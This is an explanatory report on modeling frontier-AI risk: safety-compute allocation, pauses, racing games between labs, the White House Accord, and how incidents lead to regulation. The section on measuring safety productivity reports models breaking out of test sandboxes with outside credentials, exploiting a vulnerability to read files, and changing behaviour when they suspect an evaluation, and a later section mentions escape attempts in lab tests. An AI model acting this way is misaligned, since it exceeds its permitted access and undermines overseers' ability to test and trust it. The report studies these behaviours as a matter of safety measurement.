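Gan fitted the yield to the 40 percent, which was itself a judgment, so the result is not evidence that a year's pause nearly halves the risk. With a target of 60 percent, for example, the same equation gives a yield of about 0.037, and a month of safety research removes 3.6 percent of later hazard instead of 8.3 percent.

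The target has a weak basis. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a list of tentative policy proposals that took about a week to produce. The list gives the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example," and its 40 percent describes a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) acknowledges that the switch to a pause is a modeling assumption, and that matching the target does not validate the hazard functions or the assumed returns to safety research.

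We can still use the fit to work out what the two judgments imply. For example, Gan finds that moving a lab's idle research chips into safety work during the year's pause would lower the probability to 15 percent. Someone who accepts the 75 and 40 percent figures but finds 15 percent too optimistic has to reject something else in the model, perhaps the square root in the learning equation.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline together

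Gan's main question is whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. The limit on danger is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The limit on delay is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, on the assumption that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$ units of safety knowledge, enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip in safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If the actual yield of safety research is less than $17.2/30 = 0.57$ times the fitted yield, no rule can meet the ceiling within the permitted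 delay.

A lab that put every chip into safety research would never build the final model, so a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough. Gan constructs a policy that works at a productivity of 0.69 or higher. The lab does only safety research for the first year, while its computing power quadruples. It can then follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety research. At 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. It also leaves customers without service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

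These thresholds don't depend on how dangerous AI is overall. Gan gets the same values, 0.57 and 0.69, for full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent, if the ceiling tightens to match and the year's pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion. But the thresholds depend on the judgment about the pause. A 60 percent target gives a yield about 0.43 times the fitted one, and at that yield no rule could meet the original ceiling in time. The upper threshold also depends on how long knowledge stays useful. If half of it becomes useless over the takeoff period because methods for early models fail on later ones, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, more than the fitted yield.

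A ceiling is a balancing loop that can hold down the monthly hazard and still raise the total risk of catastrophe. Gan simulates a lab that keeps to the ceiling when safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value. Development then runs 52 months late, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 percent, because a moderate hazard over many months adds up to more than a high hazard over a few.

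### Where the chips come from and when to use them

The main scenario holds the productivity of safety research constant, although stronger AI should help safety researchers too. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

If that continues, a later slowdown might be better. The AI Futures Project takes this view, since smarter AIs could help with alignment and governance, but Gan's results give it only limited support. Even when the yield triples over the takeoff period, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, because knowledge gained early offers protection for the rest of the period. The best start moves to month 9 only if half of the knowledge also stops working along the way, and even then waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 3 percentage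 points more than pausing at the beginning. In this model, the case for a late pause depends heavily on whether methods developed on weak AIs fail on strong ones.

Extra chips for safety research have to come from customers or from capability research, and Gan compares the two. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking chips from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Doing most of the extra safety work early, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51 percent. Starting from the 14.8 percent share, another chip for safety research cuts about 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slowing capability research also gives knowledge more time to build up. If safety research has only a tenth of the fitted yield, the chip does more good if it comes from customers.

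Safety research can also advance capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart. It therefore proposes that companies publish the work they do with their safety allotment, so that competitors would also benefit from any gain in capability. In Gan's model, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points in the main scenario, but raises it by 23.9 points if a fifth of safety computing power also advances capability.

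### Rivals, compliance and the supply of chips

Gan lists three things the model leaves out, including how the rival responds to the lab's pace and whether the lab complies with rules. The lab in the model obeys whatever rule it gets, but a real lab required to meet a minimum for safety research would be tempted to relabel some of its other work as safety research.

The third is any effect of the rules on computing power. A real lab with a cap on its research share could buy more chips to regain its speed. The assumption of fixed growth also makes pauses look better. Gan finds that even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points when computing power keeps growing. The lab would come back with four times as many chips and get through the dangerous levels faster. If computing power stood still, the same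 pause could only add risk. The benefit also requires step hazard to depend only on how far capability advances. If rapid advances are more dangerous in themselves, a lab that rushes to catch up after a pause could add risk.

### When better safety encourages more risk

Risk compensation is when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, it usually cancels only part of the benefit. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues (2022) modeled risk compensation in AI in a working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager, turned the model into a web tool and published an explanation of it.

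The model uses a curve showing the best performance a developer can get at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research moves the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But the developer can also use the breakthrough to build a more powerful system. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a breakthrough halves that chance at every level of performance. The risk falls to 10 percent if the developer keeps performance the same, but it stays at 20 percent if the developer switches to a more powerful system that would have carried a 40 percent risk before the breakthrough.

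Developers who compete have a strong reason to switch, and Modeling Cooperation reports that competition can eliminate the benefit of safety research. This doesn't happen if developers are already at the point where more performance is too expensive, since they can't use the extra safety to get ahead. Developers who care little about safety tend to be at that point. The model therefore implies, oddly, that safety research helps most reliably when developers are careless. If they are moderately careful, small improvements may achieve nothing, and only improvements large enough to bring them to that point are sure to help.

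Total risk ends up higher than before the breakthrough only if the improvement also works at all levels of performance and the chance of winning the competition depends on the developers' performance through one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore gives little reason to fear that safety research makes AI more dangerous, and more reason to expect that safety research will help less than its direct effect suggests. But the model ignores the possibility that a safety breakthrough leads to new technology that makes higher performance affordable, in which case even careless developers would take some extra risk.

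Weak safety rules can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI model, another that adapts it for a specialized use, and a regulator that sets safety requirements for either or both. Weak requirements can backfire under quite broad conditions, which require the first company to be willing to invest something in safety without regulation and the second to gain from taking part.

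Gan's ceiling already contains a form of risk compensation. When the ceiling $\bar c$ limits the lab, setting $\lambda = \bar c$ in the hazard equation gives the permitted pace:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{\bar c\,e^{S} - h(F)}{k(F)}.$$

More safety knowledge lets the lab go faster while its monthly hazard stays at the ceiling, so the benefit comes from fewer months of exposure. To include risk compensation without a ceiling, a modeler could make the pace rise with $S$. That would require an estimate of how strongly developers respond, which the theoretical models don't provide.

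### What could measure safety productivity

To replace the fitted yield with a measured one, a regulator would need to know how much safety research a lab did and how far it lowered the hazard. Even the amount of research is hard to determine. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety relies on best-effort labels from one week of 2026. The company does more to track how AI affects its overall progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, by internal measures, AI had caused no sustained doubling of the pace of development.

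The reduction in hazard is even harder to measure, and a better test score is a poor proxy for it. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them out of outside files and systems. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. If the hazard had fallen in the same proportion, $S$ would have risen by $\ln(39/3.1) \approx 2.5$, equivalent to 29 months of safety research at Gan's fitted yield.

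But the test counts one kind of misbehavior per scenario, while the hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per month of real use. Most sandbox violations are much less serious than a catastrophe. For example, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability to read files beyond its sandbox, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The hazard also depends on how capable the model is and how widely people use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models are better at coding and reasoning. In Gan's terms, $F$ also rose, so some of the improvement in behavior would have offset the danger added by greater capability.

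The model may also have recognized the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose, as a worst case, that the same was true in the sandbox and that the model always behaved well when it suspected a test. All of the violations would then come from the other 4 percent of scenarios, where the violation rate would be $3.1/4$, or 78 percent. The score alone can't rule out a rate that high, but nothing suggests it, and a model may behave no differently when it suspects a test.

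Anthropic has some evidence on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. Its auditors used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge then scored each test transcript. The judge found that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the company says almost nothing about how the behavior changed, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

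Anthropic's overall assessment didn't change with the sandbox score either. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for Mythos 5 in the August report and again for Mythos 5.2 in November. The risk could have changed a lot within a category as broad as "low", but a regulator can't calculate a monthly yield from that rating.

Some measurements would come closer. Testers could compare a model's behavior when it suspects a test with its behavior when it doesn't. They could also apply a safety method developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next generation, to see how much of the knowledge carries over. Gan suggests tracking how much particular safety projects reduce the assessed hazard. The outside assessors in the AI Futures Project's proposal could do this by estimating a company's risk before and after a project. Their estimates would be in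 the right units but would still be judgments, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors.

Whether safety research also advances capability may be more useful to measure first than the yield. In one of Gan's exercises, a regulator must decide how to divide computing power before learning how safety research works. In the worst case, the division leaves the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than the best choice would with full knowledge. Finding out whether safety research also advances capability would remove this loss, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. A regulator who wants to promise a limit on risk still needs to know the yield. But one who only has to divide computing power could start by testing whether safety projects make models more capable, which is much easier to measure than a fall in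 the chance of catastrophe.

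## Modeling how rival developers respond to each other

A lab that slows down to do more safety research may lose its lead, and how much the slowdown reduces the danger depends on whether rivals slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up. Modelers can describe the rivals' response with a fixed rule or work it out from what each lab wants.

### A response rule or a game

A model can use a fixed rule to link one lab's speed to another's. Suppose two labs each set the share of their computing power that goes to capability research at 20 percent plus 0.6 times the other's share. Both shares settle at 50 percent, because $20 + 0.6 \times 50 = 50$. The rule creates a reinforcing loop. If new investors push the starting figure from 20 to 21 at both labs, each lab also responds to the other's increase, and both shares rise to 52.5 percent.

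A rule like this assumes that labs will keep responding as they have in the past. It is easy to add to a simulation and doesn't require labs to be rational or well informed. To estimate it, a modeler needs a record of how labs changed speed after their rivals did, and has to separate responses to rivals from the effects of common causes. Two labs that release models in the same month may be reacting to each other, or they may both have received new chips. Small errors in the estimate also matter, because raising the multiplier from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles what the extra point from investors adds to each lab's share, from 2.5 points to 5.

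The rule is most likely to mislead when a policy changes the labs' reasons for responding. When Gan requires every racing lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which is all they have left. The extra safety work reduces the future hazard, so the labs gain less by slowing down. A rule estimated before the requirement would have kept their research share at 50 percent.

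Gan could compute that reaction because the model is a game. The modeler specifies what each lab can do, what it knows and how much it values each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can do better by changing only its own. But the value a lab places on winning and the danger it sees in the race are harder to observe than its speed. The modeler also has to assume that labs calculate well, and the game may have several equilibria without showing which one will occur.

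### A small race with numbers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. In their model, the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster for everyone.

Here is a small race of that kind, with invented numbers. Two equally skilled labs each choose to be careful or hasty. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if a careful lab wins and 25 percent if a hasty one does. Labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a hasty lab beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. Each lab values a catastrophe at 0 and, if there is no catastrophe, values its own win at 100 and its rival's at 20.

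| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Value to lab A | Value to lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 57 | 57 |
| A hasty, B careful | 21% | 63.8 | 31 |
| Both hasty | 25% | 45 | 45 |

For example, A's value in the middle row is $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0.95 \times 20 = 63.8$. A does better by being hasty whatever B does, since 63.8 is more than 57 and 45 is more than 31. The same is true of B, so both labs are hasty, and both are worse off than if both had been careful.

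Now suppose a hasty winner causes a catastrophe 40 percent of the time. If both labs are careful, neither has a reason to change, because a lab that became hasty alone would get only 51.8. If both are hasty, neither has a reason to change either, because each gets 36 and would get 28.6 by becoming careful alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, so each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is true when the chance of catastrophe is between about 34 and 57 percent. Above that range, for example at 70 percent, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

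A response rule of "match your rival" would therefore describe these labs correctly at 40 percent but not at 25 or 70 percent. The labs' behavior also depends on how much each values the other's safe win. If that value were 60 instead of 20, two careful labs would have no reason to change even at the original 25 percent.

### Short and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied how the length of a race affects the case for regulation. In their model, teams copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating a best response. Teams race in pairs for a large final prize, and each round brings a small benefit. Safe teams have a small amount deducted from their winnings and move at normal speed. Unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast in the main example but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. A third type of team starts safe and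 then copies its opponent's last move.

In a short race, the final prize matters most. Payoffs are measured per round, so two unsafe teams earn their shares of the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe teams, but they keep them only if they avoid the setback. If $p$ is the chance of a setback, both teams do better by being unsafe when $1.5(1-p) > 1$, or when $p$ is below 0.33. But unsafe behavior spreads even at much higher risks. An unsafe team gets half the prize against another unsafe team and all of it against a safe one, while a safe team gets half against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. Counting both kinds of opponent equally, the unsafe team gets three times as much of the prize, so safe behavior wins out only if $3 \times 1.5(1-p) < 1$, or when $p$ is above 0.78.

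Regulation improves the outcome of a short race only between those two levels of risk, where the teams would all be better off acting safely but come to act unsafely. At higher risks, the teams come to act safely without regulation, while at lower risks, regulation only slows a race that benefits everyone in this model.

In a long race, the benefits teams gain each round outweigh the distant prize. In one example with a 60 percent risk of a setback, safe teams and teams that copy their rivals take over. In some long races, teams are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in those races.

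That advice does not extend to AI catastrophe, because the model counts only the teams' own winnings. Sharing the setback among all the racers leaves the results unchanged, but the model still leaves out losses to people outside the race. A one-in-three chance of disaster looks acceptable only because those losses are missing. The effect of the race's length is more useful for AI risk. It suggests that a forecaster who expects powerful AI soon should also expect more corner-cutting than one who expects it in decades.

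### When firms pace themselves

The labs in the small race choose only once, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) watch each other and can switch to any speed between 0 and 1 at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed $g < 1$. Only while the leading firm's capability is above this threshold do both firms risk a disaster, which would permanently end their profits. For each unit of capability a firm gains, its own profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ and its rival's shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$.

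Firms that race go at full speed forever, while firms that pace keep level with the threshold. If the hazard $\lambda$ is the same at any distance above the threshold, two cutoffs determine what happens:

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Firms race, and permanent pacing can't last |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Firms can pace, and a permanent race can't last |

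The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get when both race instead of pace. If the hazard is below this, both prefer racing despite the danger. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is higher because the firm also loses ground to its rival.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Under the model's formulas, for firms that start level at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.345. Racing is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader who slows down until a determined rival catches up, and then resumes racing, gets only 0.340.

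Faster safety progress favors pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises gradually above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as development.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between a firm's internal progress and the deployment that reveals it. A firm can race unseen during the lag, and it keeps its lead after the rival finds out and starts racing too. Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is still possible. For the example above with a constant hazard of 0.9, that lag is 0.61 time units. At a hazard of 0.6 it falls to 0.09, and at a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is possible with any lag. Prompt disclosure therefore matters most when firms see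 the danger as moderate.

This result is hopeful for voluntary restraint, but it relies on generous assumptions. In the model, pacing carries no risk, and safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do or spend. Each firm also has only one rival, so it always knows who broke the truce.

### How much of the race comes from competition

Gan tries to measure the motives for racing. In the model, three labs each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period and keep their safety share at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Half of the industry's final value is a prize that only one lab can win, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

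Each lab slows down until one more month of delay would no longer remove enough hazard to be worthwhile. With $N$ labs, the hazard removed has to be at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.25 + 7.5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 8.25$$

percent a month. Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. A common rule for all three labs would need only 0.25 percent, because the labs would arrive together and none would gain on the others. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality: a lab that speeds up endangers all three labs but counts only its own loss. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

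| Motives for speed beyond discounting | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two motives strengthen each other, so the contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, and Gan reports the average, 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if the full-speed race has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

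These shares depend on how Gan set $\kappa$, not on measurements of real labs. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that the racing labs would pick the 50 percent research share that the scenario assumes, which attributes to the contest all the speed that the other motives don't explain. This also assumes that the labs believe the scenario's probability of catastrophe. No positive value of $\kappa$ fits when that probability is below about 11.8 percent, because the other motives alone then push the labs past a 50 percent share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't limited to a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but if a lab's leaders applied them to the race itself, the model implies that the lab would go that fast even without a prize for winning.

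The common rule also nearly stops capability research. The takeoff period ends after 69 months only because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time. If a foreign competitor limits the delay to 12 months, as in Gan's single-lab model, the best common share leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls only to 57 percent. A modeler who uses a fixed rule could also mispredict this response. Rivals in the main scenario don't react to small changes around the starting point, so a rule estimated from those changes would predict no response to a large one.

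In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race. Two labs would choose an 11 percent research share, while four would choose the maximum of 95 percent. But if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who also read what they publish.

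### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

In the small race and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger ends the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any human cognitive task. Deployment costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AI is safe and the first player to deploy gets its whole value, $V$. Otherwise each player loses $D$. The payoffs for the leader and the follower are

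$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D.$$

A player prefers to lead if $L$ is greater than $F$. The term with $D$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving $\pi V > I$. If $\pi = 0.5$ and $I = 10$, for example, each player will rush to deploy once $V$ passes 20. Deployment has a positive expected value only if $V$ is above 120 when $D$ is 100, or above 1,020 when $D$ is 1,000. The range between the two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region," widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

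The algebra is correct, but it shows only who would want to deploy if somebody is certain to deploy now. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys at that moment, with the same chance of catastrophe. If one player's decision to wait could lead the other to wait, safety research would continue, the chance of catastrophe would fall, and $D$ would no longer cancel. Tan acknowledges that the thresholds come from a static comparison and leaves the best time to deploy for future research.

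Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with the opposite result. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Its players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and treat their rival's acceleration as given. The models therefore differ on whether one side's restraint can still influence the other.

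The cancellation also requires both players' AIs to be equally safe. If one player believes its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance, a $D$ of 100 adds 10 to the value of going first, which covers the whole cost of deployment. A worse catastrophe then gives this player a stronger incentive to go first.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| Model | Who bears the loss | Can rivals see and punish a defection? | How safety improves | What can stop the race |
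|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The unsafe team, or all racers | Copiers can, one round later | It doesn't | High risk or a long race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Yes, at once or after a lag | At a fixed rate | High hazard, or moderate hazard and a short lag |
| Gan | All labs | No, each chooses once | With time, at a fixed safety share | A common rule or immediate publication |
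| Tan | Both players | No, the game ends at deployment | With time before deployment | Private liability or a shared prize |

A shared catastrophe deters the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can avoid the danger by pacing together. It doesn't deter the players in Tan's model, because they can't reduce the danger by waiting, so the shared loss cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting. Tan proposes making the player who deploys liable for the damage, since a loss that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out.

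The effect of transparency depends on whether rivals can punish each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can use this information to judge how much safety it needs to give up to win, but it can't punish a rival later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use the same information to detect and punish a rival that breaks a truce.

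Faster safety progress seems to encourage restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model and haste in Gan's, but the difference is partly a matter of definition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace develop capabilities at the speed of safety progress, so they also speed up when safety improves faster. They take on no extra risk by doing so, whereas Gan's labs give up part of the added safety. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their research share at 50 percent. They instead raise it to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent.

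### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order from the same day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence."

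The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. In the text that Gan quotes, the companies are "committed to doing this," and it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

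In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much by speeding up as it would without the accord. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change this. The audits could lower the risk by making labs do more safety research or making that research more productive, but the labs would respond by racing faster, as they do at the 25 percent safety share. Gan notes that the model can't be used to assess how well the audits would work.

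The conclusion about speed is nearly built into Gan's model, because labs choose their research share once and cannot react to anything an audit reveals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators who track unreleased models can make pacing sustainable. The accord's auditors could in principle play that role, but Gan points out that companies don't have to publish the results. Requiring companies to disclose unreleased capabilities to the other signatories would still have no effect in Gan's model, but it could matter in Fudenberg and Koh's if the companies also believe that racing is dangerous enough.

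### Whether real developers behave this way

There is little direct evidence of how rival developers respond to each other. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to get, and the 2026 papers don't estimate their modeled labs' responses from real behavior either. Tan offers anecdotes. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned, and several safety researchers who left leading labs that year complained that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. These events are consistent with a race, but they don't show that a rival's progress led any lab to cut safety work. A company might also do so to save money or because of an internal dispute.

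There is better evidence that developers think about their rivals' safety. Tan cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has argued that the company must stay at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Both have an interest in sounding responsible, and their stated motives don't show how much faster either company went as a result. The same caution applies to the support that several lab leaders expressed for pacing in September 2026, because firms that intend to keep racing might express the same support as firms that would slow down if their rivals did.

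Fast development is also poor evidence for any particular model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms race if they consider the hazard low, Gan's race mainly for the prize, and Tan's race because they expect the rival to deploy anyway. The difference matters for policy because convincing evidence of danger could slow Fudenberg and Koh's firms but would not slow Tan's players.

Choosing between game-theoretic models of racing requires evidence of how labs react to changes in each other's behavior. A researcher could record how long each lab tests a model before release, and check whether that time shrinks after a rival's launch and grows after a rival's delay. Even a few dozen such cases would give a rough estimate of how strongly labs respond to rivals and a way to test the models. Until then, modelers should run the forecast at least twice, once assuming that labs keep their speed whatever their rivals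 do and once assuming that they slow down when they can see their rivals slowing down.

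## Modeling incidents, public concern and regulation

In Gan's model, a rule shared by all labs reduces the danger far more than restraint by one lab. The labs can't impose such a rule on each other, but governments can. Governments seldom act on a forecast alone, so a model that includes regulation also has to include whatever prompts it, such as a frightening incident.

### From an incident to a change in behavior

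For an incident to make AI development safer, an AI system must cause harm or do something alarming, people must notice, they must blame AI, the public must become more concerned, a government must make a rule, and the rule must change what developers do.

| Link | Delay | What weakens it | How to model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident happens | None, since it starts the chain | AI that fails only in tests, or hides its failures | Small incidents as a smooth rate, disasters as rare events |
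| People notice | Hours to months, or never | Secrecy, especially inside companies | A probability for each incident, with a varying delay |
| People blame AI | Days to years | Several plausible causes, and parties with an interest in the answer | A probability for each incident |
| Concern rises | Days, followed by a slow decline | Other news, and getting used to such incidents | A stock that jumps and then drains |
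| A government makes a rule | Weeks under existing powers, months or years for a law or treaty | Lobbying, rivalry between states, no proposal ready | A rare event that is likelier while concern is high |
| Developers change what they do | Days for an order to withdraw a model, longer for new safety work | Poor enforcement, loopholes | A smooth adjustment, in either direction |

The delays are rough ranges, based partly on the cases below and partly on judgment. The last column matters because a model that treats rule-making as a smooth rate adds a little regulation after every small incident, while legislatures mostly either pass a law or don't. It is better to simulate many histories, some with a law and some without.

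A simple version needs only one formula. Suppose serious incidents happen at an average rate of $\nu$ a year, each leads to a rule with probability $q$, and a rule takes effect $d$ years after the incident. The chance that at least one rule is in effect by year $T$ is then

$$P = 1 - e^{-\nu q (T-d)}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one serious incident every two years. People notice 80 percent of these incidents and blame AI for 60 percent of those they notice. Concern then rises sharply half the time, and a quarter of those surges produce a rule. The chance that an incident leads to a rule is therefore $q = 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.06$. With a two-year delay, the chance that a rule is in effect within ten years is $1 - e^{-0.5 \times 0.06 \times 8}$, or 21 percent, and the chance within three years is 3 percent. Cutting the delay to one year raises the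 ten-year figure only to 24 percent but doubles the three-year figure to 6 percent. How fast governments act therefore matters most to forecasters who expect dangerous AI soon.

### Four views of warning shots

Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots, and people who share that expectation give two reasons. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different goals might try to escape before it is able to succeed. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model that is brilliant at hacking might misjudge something else that an escape requires. Either could lead to a visible failure short of catastrophe. Governments respond more easily to failures that have happened than to predicted ones, so on this view smaller disasters would lead to action.

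*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much more pessimistic. It argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not act so clumsily that people had time to shut it down. A clear disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, labs might argue that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. The supplement also cites warnings that have had little effect, such as AI systems that tried to escape in laboratory tests.

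Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do about it. She imagines a misaligned AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients by interfering with their machines. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital suspects a power cut, another suspects a bad software update, and lawyers offer explanations that suit their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

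Others conclude that preparation determines the response to a disaster. If a disaster could lead to either good or bad policy, it is worth drafting the good policy beforehand and agreeing on what would trigger it. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree in their supplement. They note that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opening. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a disaster caused by a weak AI in the same way.

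Much of this disagreement is about different links, so one model can represent all four views. The optimists expect many incidents. Elmore doubts that people will blame AI, and those who stress preparation think a government's response depends on earlier work. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an extra link, the chance that a rule covers the kind of AI that could cause a catastrophe. If that chance is 30 percent, the ten-year figure in the example falls from 21 to 7 percent.

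### Disasters and international agreements

History offers some evidence about the link from concern to rules, at least for agreements between countries.

| Event | International result | Time from event to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety programs | No agreement |
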